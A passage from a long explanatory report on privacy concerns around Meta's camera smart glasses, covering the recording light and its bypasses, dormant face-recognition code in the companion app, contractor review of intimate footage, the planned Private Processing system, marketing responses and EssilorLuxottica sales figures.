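Meta's latest quarterly results don't show whether that is happening, because they only run to 30 September, two weeks before the first pairs shipped. Total sales of the Audio would be only a partial guide. The number of buyers who had owned or nearly bought a pair with a camera would be more useful.

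### Other glasses without cameras

Amazon began selling Echo Frames, audio glasses with its Alexa assistant and no camera, in 2019, two years before Meta's first camera glasses. Echo Frames never became nearly as popular as Meta's Ray-Bans. This could mean that buyers want a camera, or that they prefer Ray-Ban glasses to Amazon's. Meta's Audio is a better test of whether buyers want a camera, because it has the same brand and much the same technology as the camera models.

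Even Realities, a startup based in Shenzhen, China, makes smart glasses with a screen but no camera. Its G2 glasses, which launched at $599 in November 2025, show messages, directions and translations as text in the lenses. They have microphones but no speakers. All of Meta's smart glasses with a screen also have a camera.

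## Whether recording lights and other safeguards protect bystanders

Wearers choose whether their glasses have a camera, so people nearby have to rely on the safeguards built into the glasses that do. A strict but fair test of each safeguard is whether it protects a bystander who knows nothing about the device from a wearer who means harm. Considerate wearers ask before they film, and well-informed bystanders can object, so neither group depends much on the safeguards.

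### How the capture LED works

Meta's main safeguard is the capture LED, a white light on the front of the frame. According to Meta's FAQ (2026), the light blinks briefly for a photo and keeps blinking throughout a video, and it has no off switch.

Ray-Ban Stories, the 2021 model, had a 0.9-millimeter recording light. The Ray-Ban Meta line that replaced it has a 2-millimeter one, according to Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025). If those figures are diameters, the newer light has about five times the area, but from three meters away it still looks only about a fourteenth as wide as the full moon.

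If something covers the recording light, the glasses disable the camera until they detect that the light is clear. Meta says every generation except Ray-Ban Stories has this check.

Meta decided against a warning sound for bystanders. The wearer hears a shutter noise, but the company says it isn't practical to make that noise loud enough for others to hear. Unlike a light, a sound would reach people facing away from the glasses, though they could easily miss it in a noisy bar.

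### Owners who defeat the light

Some owners have bypassed the recording light, and a side market has developed for disabling it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta glasses face more challenges*). On 7 July 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), Meta announced an update that disables the camera if the glasses detect that someone has damaged or destroyed the light. Meta also said it removes advertisements for tampering services, bans accounts that offer them and takes sellers to court.

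The older check, for a covered light, also had a gap. Seven weeks after the announcement, Schenck (2026), in *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole*, reported that owners could get around the check very easily and that Meta was sending out a fix. In July, Meta had said too confidently that trying to cover the light disables the camera.

Both fixes are worth having because they make covert filming harder for someone who acts on impulse. Android Central's *Meta patent might solve privacy concerns on smart glasses* describes the July update as mandatory, but only Meta knows how many altered pairs it detects. An independent laboratory could test that and publish the failure rate without publishing the methods.

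### When the camera works and the light stays off

The camera can be in use while the light is off. Meta makes the light blink when the wearer takes photos or videos to keep, but it doesn't have to blink when the AI assistant uses the camera to answer a question. Someone can therefore ask the glasses to translate a parking sign without the light alerting the people standing beside it.

Meta argues that people stop noticing a signal they see all the time, so if the light blinked at every question to the assistant, they might ignore it when someone was filming them. That concern is reasonable, but it means bystanders can't assume the camera is off when the LED is unlit. Meta promises steps such as removing key identifying information when the light stays off, but bystanders can't see whether this happens.

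The rule also varies in ways that bystanders can't be expected to know. The first Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from 2023, are built to light up whenever the camera is used, so they give bystanders more warning than some newer pairs. According to an FAQ from the retailer Sunglass Hut, the light stays on throughout a "live AI" session, in which the assistant follows what the wearer sees. So the light may come on for a long session with the assistant but not when the wearer asks it a single question.

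Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* pointed out that Meta repeatedly ties the recording light to content captured "for your gallery", a narrow wording that doesn't cover other uses of the camera.

### Whether people notice the light

A working light protects someone only if they see it, know what it means and can still do something about it. If, hypothetically, half of bystanders saw it and half of those understood it, three out of four would get no warning. The real shares are unclear because studies so far have mostly asked people about the light instead of measuring how many notice it.

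*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a research survey published in November, summarizes an interview and two-week diary study of 15 people who wore camera glasses. The wearers described how glare, distance and unfamiliarity kept people from noticing or understanding the recording light. Wearers know when they were filming and how people reacted, but they can't reliably tell whether a stranger missed the light or saw it and didn't care. According to the survey, the study did not measure how often bystanders notice the light.

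*Mind the Gap*, a larger study from China, surveyed 232 current or potential wearers and 293 bystanders about six situations, which varied by place and by whether the people knew each other. Wearers said what information and protection they would offer, and bystanders said what they expected. Bystanders wanted significantly more control over the sharing of footage, and more say before filming began, than wearers were willing to give. In sensitive places, between 65% and 90% of bystanders said they would act to defend themselves.

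People often say they would act and then don't, and attitudes in China may differ from those elsewhere. But if many bystanders would act once they knew they were being recorded, it matters more whether they notice the light. In their review of earlier work, the researchers also note that even at close range, a light doesn't alert people who are distracted, facing away or unable to see it.

In the pickup videos, the women stood face to face with the camera, so distance can't explain why the light didn't alert them. Either they didn't recognize it or the men had disabled it, and the videos alone don't show which. More people will learn what the light means as the glasses spread. But it comes on when the recording starts, so the glasses capture the first moments before anyone can object.

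Researchers could test the recording light directly with a fairly simple experiment. An actor wearing the glasses would talk to volunteers, with the light blinking in half of the conversations, and researchers would then ask the volunteers whether they thought they had been filmed. Repeating this in sunlight and at several distances would show how much the light protects people who know nothing about it. By a strict standard it gives very little protection, because it depends on bystanders knowing what it means and, when someone tampers with it, on Meta detecting the tampering.

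### Meta's plans to recognize faces

Face recognition would let a wearer identify strangers as well as film them. Meta considered it for its first glasses in 2021 but held back over technical and ethical concerns. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta had revived the idea under the internal name "Name Tag" and might release it that year. *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), the Oman Observer's reprint of the article, says the feature would not identify just anyone, and that Meta was considering limiting it to people the wearer is connected to on a Meta service and strangers with a public account on a site such as Instagram.

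Glasses that recognize only the wearer's friends would be little help to someone harassing strangers. If they also recognized people with public Instagram accounts, the man who approached Kassy Zanjani in a Vancouver restaurant could have learned her name without speaking to her.

The feature could also help people with little or no sight. Mike Buckley, who runs Be My Eyes, a company that makes technology for blind people, had discussed face-recognizing glasses with Meta for a year and called them "so important and powerful" for this group. Meta had planned to offer Name Tag first to people at a conference for the blind. But an internal memo recommended launching "during a dynamic political environment", when groups likely to attack Meta would be busy with other concerns. That advice suggests Meta may have doubted it could win over its critics.

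Meta's own privacy review is a safeguard that applies before such a feature reaches anyone's glasses. It could protect even bystanders who have never heard of the device, since they don't have to do anything. According to the same article, Meta relaxed that review in January 2025, limiting how long it takes and giving privacy teams less influence over releases.

### What the companion app contained

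On 4 June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that Meta had been adding parts of a face-recognition system to its AI app since January, though the feature was not switched on. Owners need the app for key features of the glasses, and it had more than 50 million downloads.

A technical account appeared the same day. Buchodi (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, described three AI models in the Android version of the app and a database for storing faces. They work together like this:

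1. The first model finds any faces in a picture.
2. The second crops each face and lines it up, so that the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place.
3. The third turns the face into a list of 2,048 numbers, called an embedding. Developers train such models so that two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones.
4. The app compares the new list with the lists it has stored for known people.
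5. If one is similar enough, the app looks up the name and shows the message "Person recognized". If none is, it saves the cropped face and its embedding in a folder called NameTagsPending.

The comparison in the fourth step uses cosine similarity. The app treats each list as an arrow in a space with 2,048 dimensions and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. Because it scales every arrow to a length of 1, it only has to multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the 2,048 results. A total of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a total near 0 means the faces have little in common.

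Each embedding takes up 8,192 bytes, so a thousand would need about 8 megabytes, roughly as much as a few photos. A phone could easily store one for everyone its owner knows and search them without an internet connection.

Buchodi tested the process with a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault. With no faces stored, the app saved the portrait and its embedding as an unknown person. With one matching embedding stored, it announced that it had recognized Foucault. Buchodi had to start the process manually and supply the picture.

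Buchodi did not claim that Meta was secretly identifying people. The feature's controls did not appear on an ordinary account, and the screen that the notification should open was missing. Buchodi also did not see Meta send anyone's identity to the database. EFF confirmed the findings by static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it.

The test also can't show how accurate the system would be on a street. Suppose it confused two different people once in a million comparisons. If a wearer had 1,000 stored contacts and passed 500 strangers a day, the glasses would make 500,000 comparisons a day and give a stranger the wrong name about every other day. Such errors would hurt blind users most, because they couldn't check the name against the face.

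### Meta's response

Meta removed nearly all of the facial recognition code on 5 June, the day after WIRED's report, and denied that the timing was related, according to The Next Web. Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026) reported that Andy Stone, a Meta vice president, called the feature exploratory. In February the company had said it was "still thinking through options". Companies sometimes put unfinished features into apps and later abandon them, so this may have been literally true, but by then Meta had been shipping parts of a working system for a month.

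Removing the code did not end the project. EFF says Meta wouldn't tell WIRED whether it planned to bring the system back or what it had done with any data from internal tests. Later in June, *Meta Is Testing Police Surveillance Tech for Its Smart Glasses* (Pero, 2026) summarized license documents that linked a test version to Rank One, which sells face recognition to the US Marshals Service. Biometric Update wrote in July that Rank One's code was gone from the app but Meta's license reportedly remained active. The American Civil Liberties Union and 75 other organizations have asked Meta to give up the plan.

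In August, a newly published Meta patent document described a system that would identify people by their faces and assemble clips of them into a highlight reel (Cox, 2026, *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*). Companies patent many ideas they never sell, so the patent document is weaker evidence of Meta's intentions than code on people's phones.

Meta could limit recognition to people who have signed up to be recognized. That would come close to passing the strict test, because a bystander who had never heard of the feature would have no name in the database. But the glasses would still have to analyze every face in view to find the people who had signed up. The version Buchodi examined would have kept the faces it didn't recognize and their embeddings, so Meta would also have to delete those immediately.

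Limits on Meta's own face recognition feature cannot stop a wearer from using another company's. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Ray-Ban Meta glasses to PimEyes, a commercial face search engine, and identified strangers on the Boston subway. Their system also returned addresses and phone numbers from public sources. Meta replied that the same software could work with almost any camera, much as it does about covert filming. Preventing this kind of identification would take limits on the search engines as well as on the glasses.

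### Glasses that are always watching

Meta has also been working on "super sensing" glasses that would record the wearer's day. Two days after Meta announced its July update against tampering, the Financial Times reported on an internal prototype that records audio continuously and takes a photo every few seconds. One photo every five seconds would add up to 8,640 over a 12-hour day. According to TechRadar's *Meta’s super-sensing AI glasses are still in the works*, the assistant could then remind the wearer whether there was milk in the fridge or give the name of someone they had met before.

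The capture LED is poorly suited to such a device. If it blinked all day, people could not tell when the wearer was filming them on purpose and, by Meta's own reasoning, would soon ignore it, but if it stayed off, they would have no warning. Zuckerberg has questioned whether the light should stay on and raised the possibility of a different signal, according to one of the people who spoke to The New York Times.

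Executives also considered uploading information extracted from the photos and audio instead of the recordings. That would keep pictures of strangers off Meta's servers, but a note that a particular woman was at a clinic at three o'clock can harm her as much as a photo of her in the waiting room.

Recording less is a more promising approach. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* summarizes a study in which 150 people judged, from videos, continuous recording and recording triggered only by speech. They rated the speech-triggered kind better on some measures of privacy and social fear. It would spare people sitting quietly on a train, but not anyone in a conversation with the wearer.

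Meta has not announced plans to sell super-sensing glasses. If it sold them, even a well-meaning wearer would record everyone they met, so the strict test would hardly matter.

### A hardware lock on the sensors

Another Meta patent document describes a switch that cuts off the camera and microphone through the device's circuits. Phones usually mute their microphones in software, which a hacker might reverse. With this switch, no app, update or remote attack could turn the sensors back on, and only verified hardware, such as a button, could trigger the cutoff.

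Tangermann (2026), in *Meta Working on "Kill Switch" in Face of Overwhelming Disgust*, writes that Meta received the patent in August, but the document's number is in the format used for published applications, so the patent office may not have approved it yet. Meta filed the application on 6 February, three weeks before the Swedish newspapers reported on its contractors, so that report cannot have been the reason for the filing.

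The lock would help wearers who fear hackers, and their families at home. It does not protect anyone from a wearer who means harm, because the wearer decides whether to press the button. It could help considerate wearers if other people could see that it was on. Solos, a smaller maker of smart glasses, offers a simpler safeguard, a plastic shield that covers the camera, which a nervous friend can understand immediately.

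### Apps that warn of nearby glasses

Some bystanders have begun to rely on phone apps that alert them when camera glasses are near. Hutchinson describes a new market in these apps, which can scan the Bluetooth signals that many wearable devices send out for ones that seem to come from a maker of smart glasses.

This method can give false alarms and can miss camera glasses. An app that recognizes only the manufacturer may mistake a Meta headset, or the Ray-Ban Meta Audio, for glasses with a camera. Bluetooth also passes through walls, so the glasses it detects may be in the apartment next door. The app may miss a brand that isn't on its list, or a pair that isn't sending a recognizable signal.

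Where smart glasses are rare, most of a detection app's alerts can be false. Suppose one café in 50 has a pair inside, and an app detects 90% of them but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other cafés. Out of 1,000 cafés, it would give 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so only about 27% of its alerts would be right. That share would rise as the glasses became more common.

Even a correct alert doesn't show who is wearing the glasses or whether they are recording, so a stranger could accuse an innocent owner. The apps also fail the first half of the strict test, because only people who already know about the glasses will install one. The apps are more useful to a theater or clinic that wants to know when to look for glasses.

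### Protection that asks nothing of the bystander

Researchers have tried to build protection into the camera, the surroundings or the bystander's own clothing. The table uses examples from *Mind the Gap*'s review of earlier work.

| Approach | What a bystander has to do | Weakness against a hostile wearer |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared lights that blind cameras | Wear them in advance | People rarely know when they will need them |
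| A marker or gesture that means "don't film me" | Learn it and use it in time | Works only if the glasses obey it |
| A wireless signal that carries a person's privacy choices | Set it up beforehand | Works only if manufacturers adopt it |
| Software that hides everyone except the person the wearer is dealing with | Nothing | Leaves that person visible |
| A shutter that closes when the wearer's eye movements suggest a private situation | Nothing | Depends on how the wearer behaves |

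Detecting a bystander's signal is also hard. BystandARIA, a research system, is designed to detect lights carried by bystanders in video from Meta's experimental Project Aria glasses. It was 85% accurate in a test.

Software that hides other people works well when a tourist films a cathedral, because it removes strangers from the background without their having to ask. If a man films a woman he is trying to pick up, the software would hide the bystanders but not her.

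*Mind the Gap* also asked 20 researchers and experienced users to assess 12 protective technologies. It found that signals strong enough to notice tend to disrupt conversation, while tools that let bystanders refuse make them responsible for protecting themselves. The paper therefore recommends different protections for different places, with automatic limits in the most sensitive ones.

A camera that automatically stopped recording in a changing room would come closest to passing the strict test. The people inside would not need to know anything about smart glasses to be protected, and the wearer could not override the block. The camera would need a reliable way to recognize the room, perhaps a transmitter by the door, and every manufacturer would have to make glasses that worked with it. The same rule would be much harder to apply on a beach or in a bar, where many people film with their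 friends' consent.

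## What Meta and its contractors can see and hear

Someone who films only willing friends may still be sending pictures of them to Meta. That depends mostly on whether the wearer just takes a photo or asks the glasses' AI assistant, Meta AI, about something in view, and the two look much the same to onlookers.

### A photo and a question

Suppose a man wearing Ray-Ban Metas photographs his daughter blowing out her birthday candles. A minute later he looks at the cake box and says, "Hey Meta, how long will this keep?" A guest is standing behind the box, and a letter from the bank is beside it.

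The glasses store the photo of his daughter until he imports it to his phone. Meta says "You, and only you" can see such pictures unless he shares them. Meta does collect a few facts about the photo, such as the date and time, under its privacy policy for devices (Meta, 2025).

When he asks the question, the glasses record his voice and take a picture for the assistant to analyze. The picture doesn't appear in his camera roll, but Meta stores it, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* (2026). It may show the guest and the letter as well as the box. Meta may use the picture and the recording to improve its AI models, and its contractors may review them. The policy also lets Meta share his question and the picture with other companies.

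"You, and only you" therefore describes the photos a wearer takes, but not the ones the assistant takes to answer questions. Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a guide for shop staff, does mention the contractors. It also advises staff to acknowledge a customer's concern honestly, "shifting the focus to photo privacy and the bystander LED" as the customer's confidence grows. Photo privacy is the strongest part of Meta's case, but a customer who plans to ask the assistant many questions also needs to know what happens to the photos it takes.

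Live translation is more private than asking the assistant a question. The glasses and the phone app process the conversation themselves and delete the audio when the wearer has finished. Meta's voice recordings include background sound, so Meta may keep more from a stranger who is talking nearby when the wearer asks the assistant a question than from one whose words the glasses translate.

### Settings the wearer controls

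The table shows how Meta's terms and help pages treat the main uses in the United States. Muse has its own data terms.

| Use | What reaches Meta | How long Meta keeps it | What the wearer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a photo or video | Date, time and technical details | Not specified in the device policy | Keep the picture itself off Meta's servers by not sharing it |
| Turning on "cloud media" | The photos and videos | 30 days | Turn it off, or delete pictures in the app's gallery |
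| Asking about something in view | The picture the assistant takes | Not specified in the device policy | Turn off "Hey Meta", or delete the interaction |
| Speaking to the assistant | Recording and transcript | Up to a year | Delete them, but not prevent storage |
| Setting off the assistant by accident | Recording and transcript | Up to 90 days after Meta detects the mistake | Delete them sooner |

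The retention periods for voice recordings come from Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025). If Meta's systems don't detect that an activation was accidental, Meta can keep the recording for up to a year, like any other. Owners can listen to the recordings Meta has kept through the app's voice activity log, and Engadget's reporter expects most owners to be surprised by how much they find.

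In April 2025 Meta emailed American owners that they could no longer stop it from storing their voice recordings (MacRumors, 2025). The assistant's use of the camera would also stay on unless they turned off "Hey Meta". Owners in the European Union can still refuse voice storage. In India, Meta stores recordings only if the owner agrees, and the voice controls work even if the owner refuses, so Meta evidently doesn't need to keep a recording to carry out a command. It keeps American ones to improve its products.

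Since 27 May 2026, Meta has used European owners' interactions with its assistant to improve its AI, according to Sunglass Hut's guide.

It is less clear whether Meta can train its models on photos in the cloud. MacRumors reported in 2025 that Meta could use media sent to its servers through the cloud setting to improve its products. In August 2026 Meta told Engadget that it doesn't use the content of people's photos and videos for advertising or AI training, whatever the cloud setting. The newer statement should carry more weight, but Sunglass Hut's guide still describes cloud services as a separate case with their own policies. Wearers who don't want to rely on Meta's word can leave cloud media off, but they lose features such as sending a photo by voice.

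Engadget also suggests not using the assistant around documents with personal details. That is good advice for the man with the cake box, who can move the bank letter, but a blind wearer may be using the glasses to read it. Meta's handling of the pictures is therefore riskiest for blind wearers, who also have the best reason to own camera glasses.

### What the workers in Nairobi saw

In late February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published the investigation of Meta's contractors that gave rise to the nickname "pervert glasses". They worked on it with Naipanoi Lepapa, a freelance journalist in Kenya. The reporters spoke to more than 30 employees of Sama, a company in Nairobi that Meta had hired, according to ChannelNews' *Meta Employees Caught Viewing Intimate Footage Through Smart Glasses*. Sama's workers labeled objects such as plants and vehicles in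 the footage so that Meta's AI could learn to recognize them. They also read transcripts to check whether the assistant had answered questions correctly, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments*.

The workers said they had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank card details. "We see everything — from living rooms to naked bodies," one said, as quoted in PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage Taken on Meta Smart* (2026). Another described a video in which a man puts his glasses on the bedside table and leaves the room. His wife then comes in and changes her clothes. Futurism's *Reality Check* retells the case, which is worse than most because the woman filmed didn't own the glasses.

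Some of the footage probably reached Nairobi because the assistant had switched on by mistake. UploadVR points to a software update that let the assistant take a picture whenever an ordinary question seemed to need one, such as "what kind of plant is this?" The update made the assistant more natural to use, but it also meant that glasses that wrongly detected the words "Hey Meta" could photograph a room without anyone asking. In the United States and Canada, the footage can also include video from Live AI sessions. The bedside video sounds more like one of these sessions than a single accidental picture, since it lasted long enough for one person to leave and another to come in.

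Even rare mistakes could produce many intimate recordings. If each of the 7 million pairs Meta sold in 2025 switched on by accident once a month, that would make 84 million activations a year. If one in 10,000 of those caught something intimate, there would be 8,400 intimate recordings a year, though reviewers would see only some of them. Both rates are invented for illustration, and Meta hasn't published the real ones.

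The newspapers rely on testimony, but it comes from many workers, and Meta has not denied that contractors review footage. Meta says it "sometimes" uses contractors to review what people share with Meta AI, as many other companies do, and that it filters the data to protect people's privacy. The workers' accounts suggest that the filter misses a good deal, although they can't show how often. Users also didn't choose to share the pictures that their glasses took by mistake.

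News reports disagree about whether owners had agreed to this. Fortune (2026) reported that the footage came from users who opt in to sharing data for AI training, while The Decoder wrote that users can't turn the processing off. Meta's policy is closer to The Decoder's account. Owners can decline to share extra data about how they use the device, but using the assistant still opts them in to having their questions used for training.

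Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation appeared, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The reviewing continued, and in August Meta was still defending its use of contractors to Engadget. By then it also faced lawsuits over the practice.

Meta has some protections for voice recordings. Reviewers work on monitored systems, and Meta changes the pitch of the voices they hear. This makes speakers harder to recognize, but reviewers can still hear any name or card number someone says aloud.

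### How Private Processing would work

On the first day of Connect, Meta's engineers described Private Processing, a system meant to keep the company from seeing what its glasses send to the cloud. Meta (2025) had introduced an earlier version for WhatsApp. The system relies on confidential computing, which processes data inside a part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't look into.

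Ordinary encryption protects data in transit or on a disk, but a server normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, and whoever runs the server could then read it. Confidential computing prevents this with special processors that set aside an isolated zone, called a trusted execution environment, where only the program running there can read the data. A virtual machine that runs in such a zone is called confidential. *The Day the Provider*, an analysis of the WhatsApp version, explains that the design keeps out the server's operating system and Meta's own administrators.

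The glasses need the cloud because they are too small to run demanding AI models. Meta has in mind tasks such as live transcription and searching a wearer's past conversations. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*, describes the process, which would go roughly like this:

1. The glasses collect anonymous tokens in advance, at random times. A token lets them use the service without telling Meta whose glasses they are.
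2. They connect through a relay run by another company. In the WhatsApp version, the relay strips out the sender's network address, which could otherwise help to identify the person. A gateway then picks a confidential virtual machine.
3. The machine proves to the glasses what hardware and software it is running. The glasses compare this proof with a public ledger of every version Meta uses. Meta can add entries to the ledger but can't change or delete old ones.
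4. If the proof doesn't match, the glasses won't connect. If it does, they send the request in encrypted form.
5. The machine decrypts the request inside the isolated zone, does the work and returns the answer.
6. If the system has to remember something, it encrypts the information with a key from the user before the information leaves the zone. Meta stores the result but doesn't have the key. When the wearer needs the information again, the glasses or phone gives the key to another machine that has passed the same check.

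The third step matters most because, without it, a wearer would have to take Meta's word that the machine at the other end was running the promised program and not one that copies everything.

Search also happens inside the isolated zone. An encrypted database hides its contents, but its operator can still see when and how often someone looks things up. If someone kept returning to the records of one afternoon, that pattern would reveal something about them.

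### What the wearer would still have to trust

If Private Processing works, it would keep a curious employee, a contractor or a thief who copied Meta's stored files from seeing users' data. It would also make it hard for Meta to weaken the protection secretly, because the altered software would either fail the check or show up in the ledger. If the questions that reached Nairobi had gone through such a system, Sama's workers could not have seen the pictures.

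Wearers would still depend on the chipmakers. The WhatsApp version uses AMD and Nvidia hardware, and a serious flaw in either could let an attacker into the isolated zone. Meta has acknowledged that when several Nvidia Hopper processors work together, the connection between them isn't encrypted, PPC Land reported, and it was considering newer chips that could fix this. An attacker would probably need physical access to the servers to exploit the gap, so it is a small worry for most people.

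The relay company also has to be independent of Meta, since pooling their records could help trace requests back to people. The glasses run Meta's software, capture everything before encrypting it, and check the cloud machine. A bad update to the glasses could therefore undo the protection without any change to the cloud.

Outsiders can check some of this. The public ledger shows them when Meta changes the software, but an entry only identifies a program, so someone still has to examine the program to find out what it does. For WhatsApp, Meta published a technical guide, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), along with parts of the system for researchers to inspect, and it pays for reports of flaws. Meta should do at least as much for the glasses, including giving researchers access to the software that runs on the frame. Researchers should look especially hard at the error reports. Meta's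 engineers can't inspect a confidential machine's memory when something breaks, so they will want other information from it, which could include something private.

These protections are not yet in place. At the time of Connect, Meta had not released Private Processing for the glasses or decided which features would use it. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reported two days later that the company was still preparing it, and there was no sign of a release by early December.

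Which features Private Processing covers may matter more than the encryption. If it covers only a new memory feature, and questions about a cake box still go to Meta as they do now, contractors can keep reviewing the pictures. Meta has a reason to limit the coverage, because it can't train its models on material it can't read. It could instead ask wearers to donate particular questions for training. That would give it less data, but it would then be accurate to say that wearers "share" it.

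Private Processing protects the wearer's data from Meta but does not protect bystanders from the wearer. The guest behind the cake box would benefit a little because no contractor would see her, but the man would still have whatever his glasses recorded, and he would hold the key. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, told Fried that such processing does not solve the problem of "pushing embedded surveillance systems out into the world".

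Private Processing may even lead wearers to record more. It is meant to reassure the many people who would hesitate to let Meta keep a searchable history of their conversations. If it does, their friends and colleagues would appear in more of these histories, with no more say than they have over the notes Muse keeps.

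## Meta's campaign to change public opinion, and how buyers responded

Meta has to win over the people who might buy its glasses and the people around those who wear them. In 2026 it tried celebrity designers, measures against misuse and promises about privacy. Sales figures give some idea of how buyers responded, but they are poor evidence of what everyone else thinks.

### Kylie Jenner and LISA

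Meta launched its own brand of glasses on 23 June with Kylie Jenner, the reality-television star and cosmetics entrepreneur, as the face of the range. She had helped design one style, Starfire. At Connect three months later, Meta introduced a pair designed with LISA, a singer in the K-pop group Blackpink.

Officially, the two women are designers and ambassadors, but marketing experts saw further reasons for choosing Jenner. In AdNews' *Meta Glasses launch sparks surveillance backlash and advertiser reckoning* (2026), Matt Thomas, who runs a reputation consultancy, took the choice as a sign that Meta's next challenge "isn't technical adoption, it's social adoption". He said that young women have been slower to take up wearable technology and that Jenner's job was to make the glasses feel normal and desirable. Alex D'Asta of the research firm Cubery expected her to soften the glasses' association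 with surveillance. In *Meta’s Smart Glasses PR Cleanup Campaign Is in Full Swing*, Pero (2026) suggested that Meta may have picked women to "neutralize" the idea that its glasses are for perverts.

Pero offers this as a possibility. The simpler explanation is that Meta wants more female customers, though one advertisement can serve both purposes. The timing also gives his reading little support. The nickname already existed in June, but it spread most widely in July, after Jenner's launch, and designing glasses with a celebrity presumably takes months. His reading fits LISA's pair a little better, since Meta announced it after the worst of the criticism.

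Critics online also contrasted Jenner's advertisements with footage of her complaining that paparazzi watched her constantly. Thomas had called the campaign "high risk, high reward" because consumers might think Meta was playing down their concerns instead of addressing them. This is a weakness of using celebrities, because Jenner can make the glasses more fashionable, but Kassy Zanjani and the other women in the pickup videos had no complaint about how the glasses looked.

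### The answer to "pervert glasses"

Meta's reply in August was more practical. MediaPost's *Meta Responds To 'Pervert Glasses' Backlash* (2026) describes bans on Meta's platforms, updated hardware safeguards and attempts to curb viral harassment trends. Instagram's promise to remove harassing videos and the July update against tampering with the recording light fit this description.

Unlike advertising, these measures make covert filming harder or less rewarding. They have obvious gaps, though, since a man whose video disappears from Instagram can post it on TikTok.

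Meta tried to reassure people at Connect. Pero calls the event a cleanup, citing among other things the Ray-Bans without a camera and Private Processing, a planned system for hiding requests from Meta's staff. That is his interpretation, and Zuckerberg says the camera-free pair was already in development.

Two days after the keynote, The Business Index's *Zuckerberg plans a privacy fightback against Meta's 'pervert glasses' label* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg knows the nickname and plans to fight it. The newsletter raised the question of whether Meta has a technology problem or a trust problem that no marketing could fix. It probably has both. Better engineering could make the recording light harder to defeat, but people who remember what the contractors in Nairobi saw may still not believe Meta's next promise. Bosworth's talk of "social learning" suggests he expects people to get used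 to the glasses in time, but judging by the campaign, Meta doesn't want to rely on that.

### Pairs sold, money taken and glasses worn

EssilorLuxottica, which makes the glasses with Meta, publishes most of the useful sales figures. Its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) gives the count for 2025, and its *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026) and *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) give the growth rates for 2026. UploadVR reported the earlier figures. ABC Bourse's *EssilorLuxottica ralentit moins que prévu au 3e trimestre* (2026) gives the amount in euros, and DoNews reported the Reality Labs revenue.

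| Period | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to February 2025 | 2 million pairs | Ray-Ban Meta |
| By mid-2025 | Sales more than tripled in a year | Ray-Ban Meta |
| All of 2025 | More than 7 million pairs | AI glasses of all brands |
| April to June 2026 | Revenue almost doubled in a year | AI glasses |
| July to September 2026 | €486 million, up 20% in a year | AI glasses and Nuance Audio hearing glasses |
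| July to September 2026 | $443 million | Everything Reality Labs sells, including VR headsets |

Customers bought more than three times as many pairs in 2025 as they had from the release of the first Ray-Ban Metas to the end of 2024. EssilorLuxottica planned to be able to make 10 million pairs a year by the end of 2026, so it was preparing for sales to rise by about another 40%.

Several of these figures measure different things. A manufacturer counts a pair as shipped when it leaves for a shop, where it may sit unsold for months. Revenue depends on the price as well as the number of pairs. If a company sold 20% more glasses at an average price 20% lower, its revenue would fall by 4%, even though more people were wearing its cameras.

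Neither figure measures how many people use the glasses. The correspondent for The Economist who wore his Ray-Ban Metas only as sunglasses counts as a sale, and so does Danielle, who told Engadget that hers had become a paperweight. Someone who needs glasses to see, however, may wear a pair with a camera all day, so bystanders encounter it far more often than a pair of sunglasses. In April, Meta and EssilorLuxottica released two Ray-Ban styles designed for prescription wearers. EssilorLuxottica (2026) reported that they were "off to a strong start", but they had been on sale for only eight days.

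AI glasses have sold well, but EssilorLuxottica listed them, along with US tariffs, among the factors that affected its operating margin in 2025.

Meta's own results are less informative because Reality Labs combines glasses with headsets. In Meta's third-quarter release, Zuckerberg celebrated Muse and a new AI model but did not mention glasses. At the exchange rate of the time, EssilorLuxottica's wearables brought in about $545 million, more than all of Reality Labs. The two figures should not be added together, because both companies may earn money from the same pair of glasses.

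EssilorLuxottica says it has kept its lead in wearables but gives no market share figure. Google could soon challenge that lead, since it plans to launch glasses with its Gemini assistant by the end of 2026.

### Why growth slowed over the summer

In August, Hutchinson described sales as robust despite the misuse and the bans. But EssilorLuxottica's latest figures then went only to the end of June, and the backlash grew much louder in July. The third-quarter figures are therefore the first that could show whether the backlash put buyers off.

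Growth slowed sharply that quarter. The 20% figure includes Nuance Audio and the near-doubling in the spring didn't, but that difference can't explain the gap. If AI glasses had still been growing by 90%, Nuance Audio would have had to supply more than a third of wearables revenue a year earlier and none this year. A Reuters story carried by KSL, *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, says directly that sales growth slowed for the Ray-Bans made with Meta.

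Wearables contributed more than 4 percentage points of EssilorLuxottica's 11.7% growth in the third quarter of 2025, and about 1.2 points of its 7.2% growth a year later.

The timing fits the idea that the backlash hurt sales, but so do at least three less dramatic explanations:

- **A hard year to beat.** Sales had grown so fast in 2025 that the same number of extra pairs now makes a smaller percentage.
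- **Waiting for new models.** The third-generation Ray-Bans went on sale a week before the quarter ended, and people who expected them had reason to put off buying.
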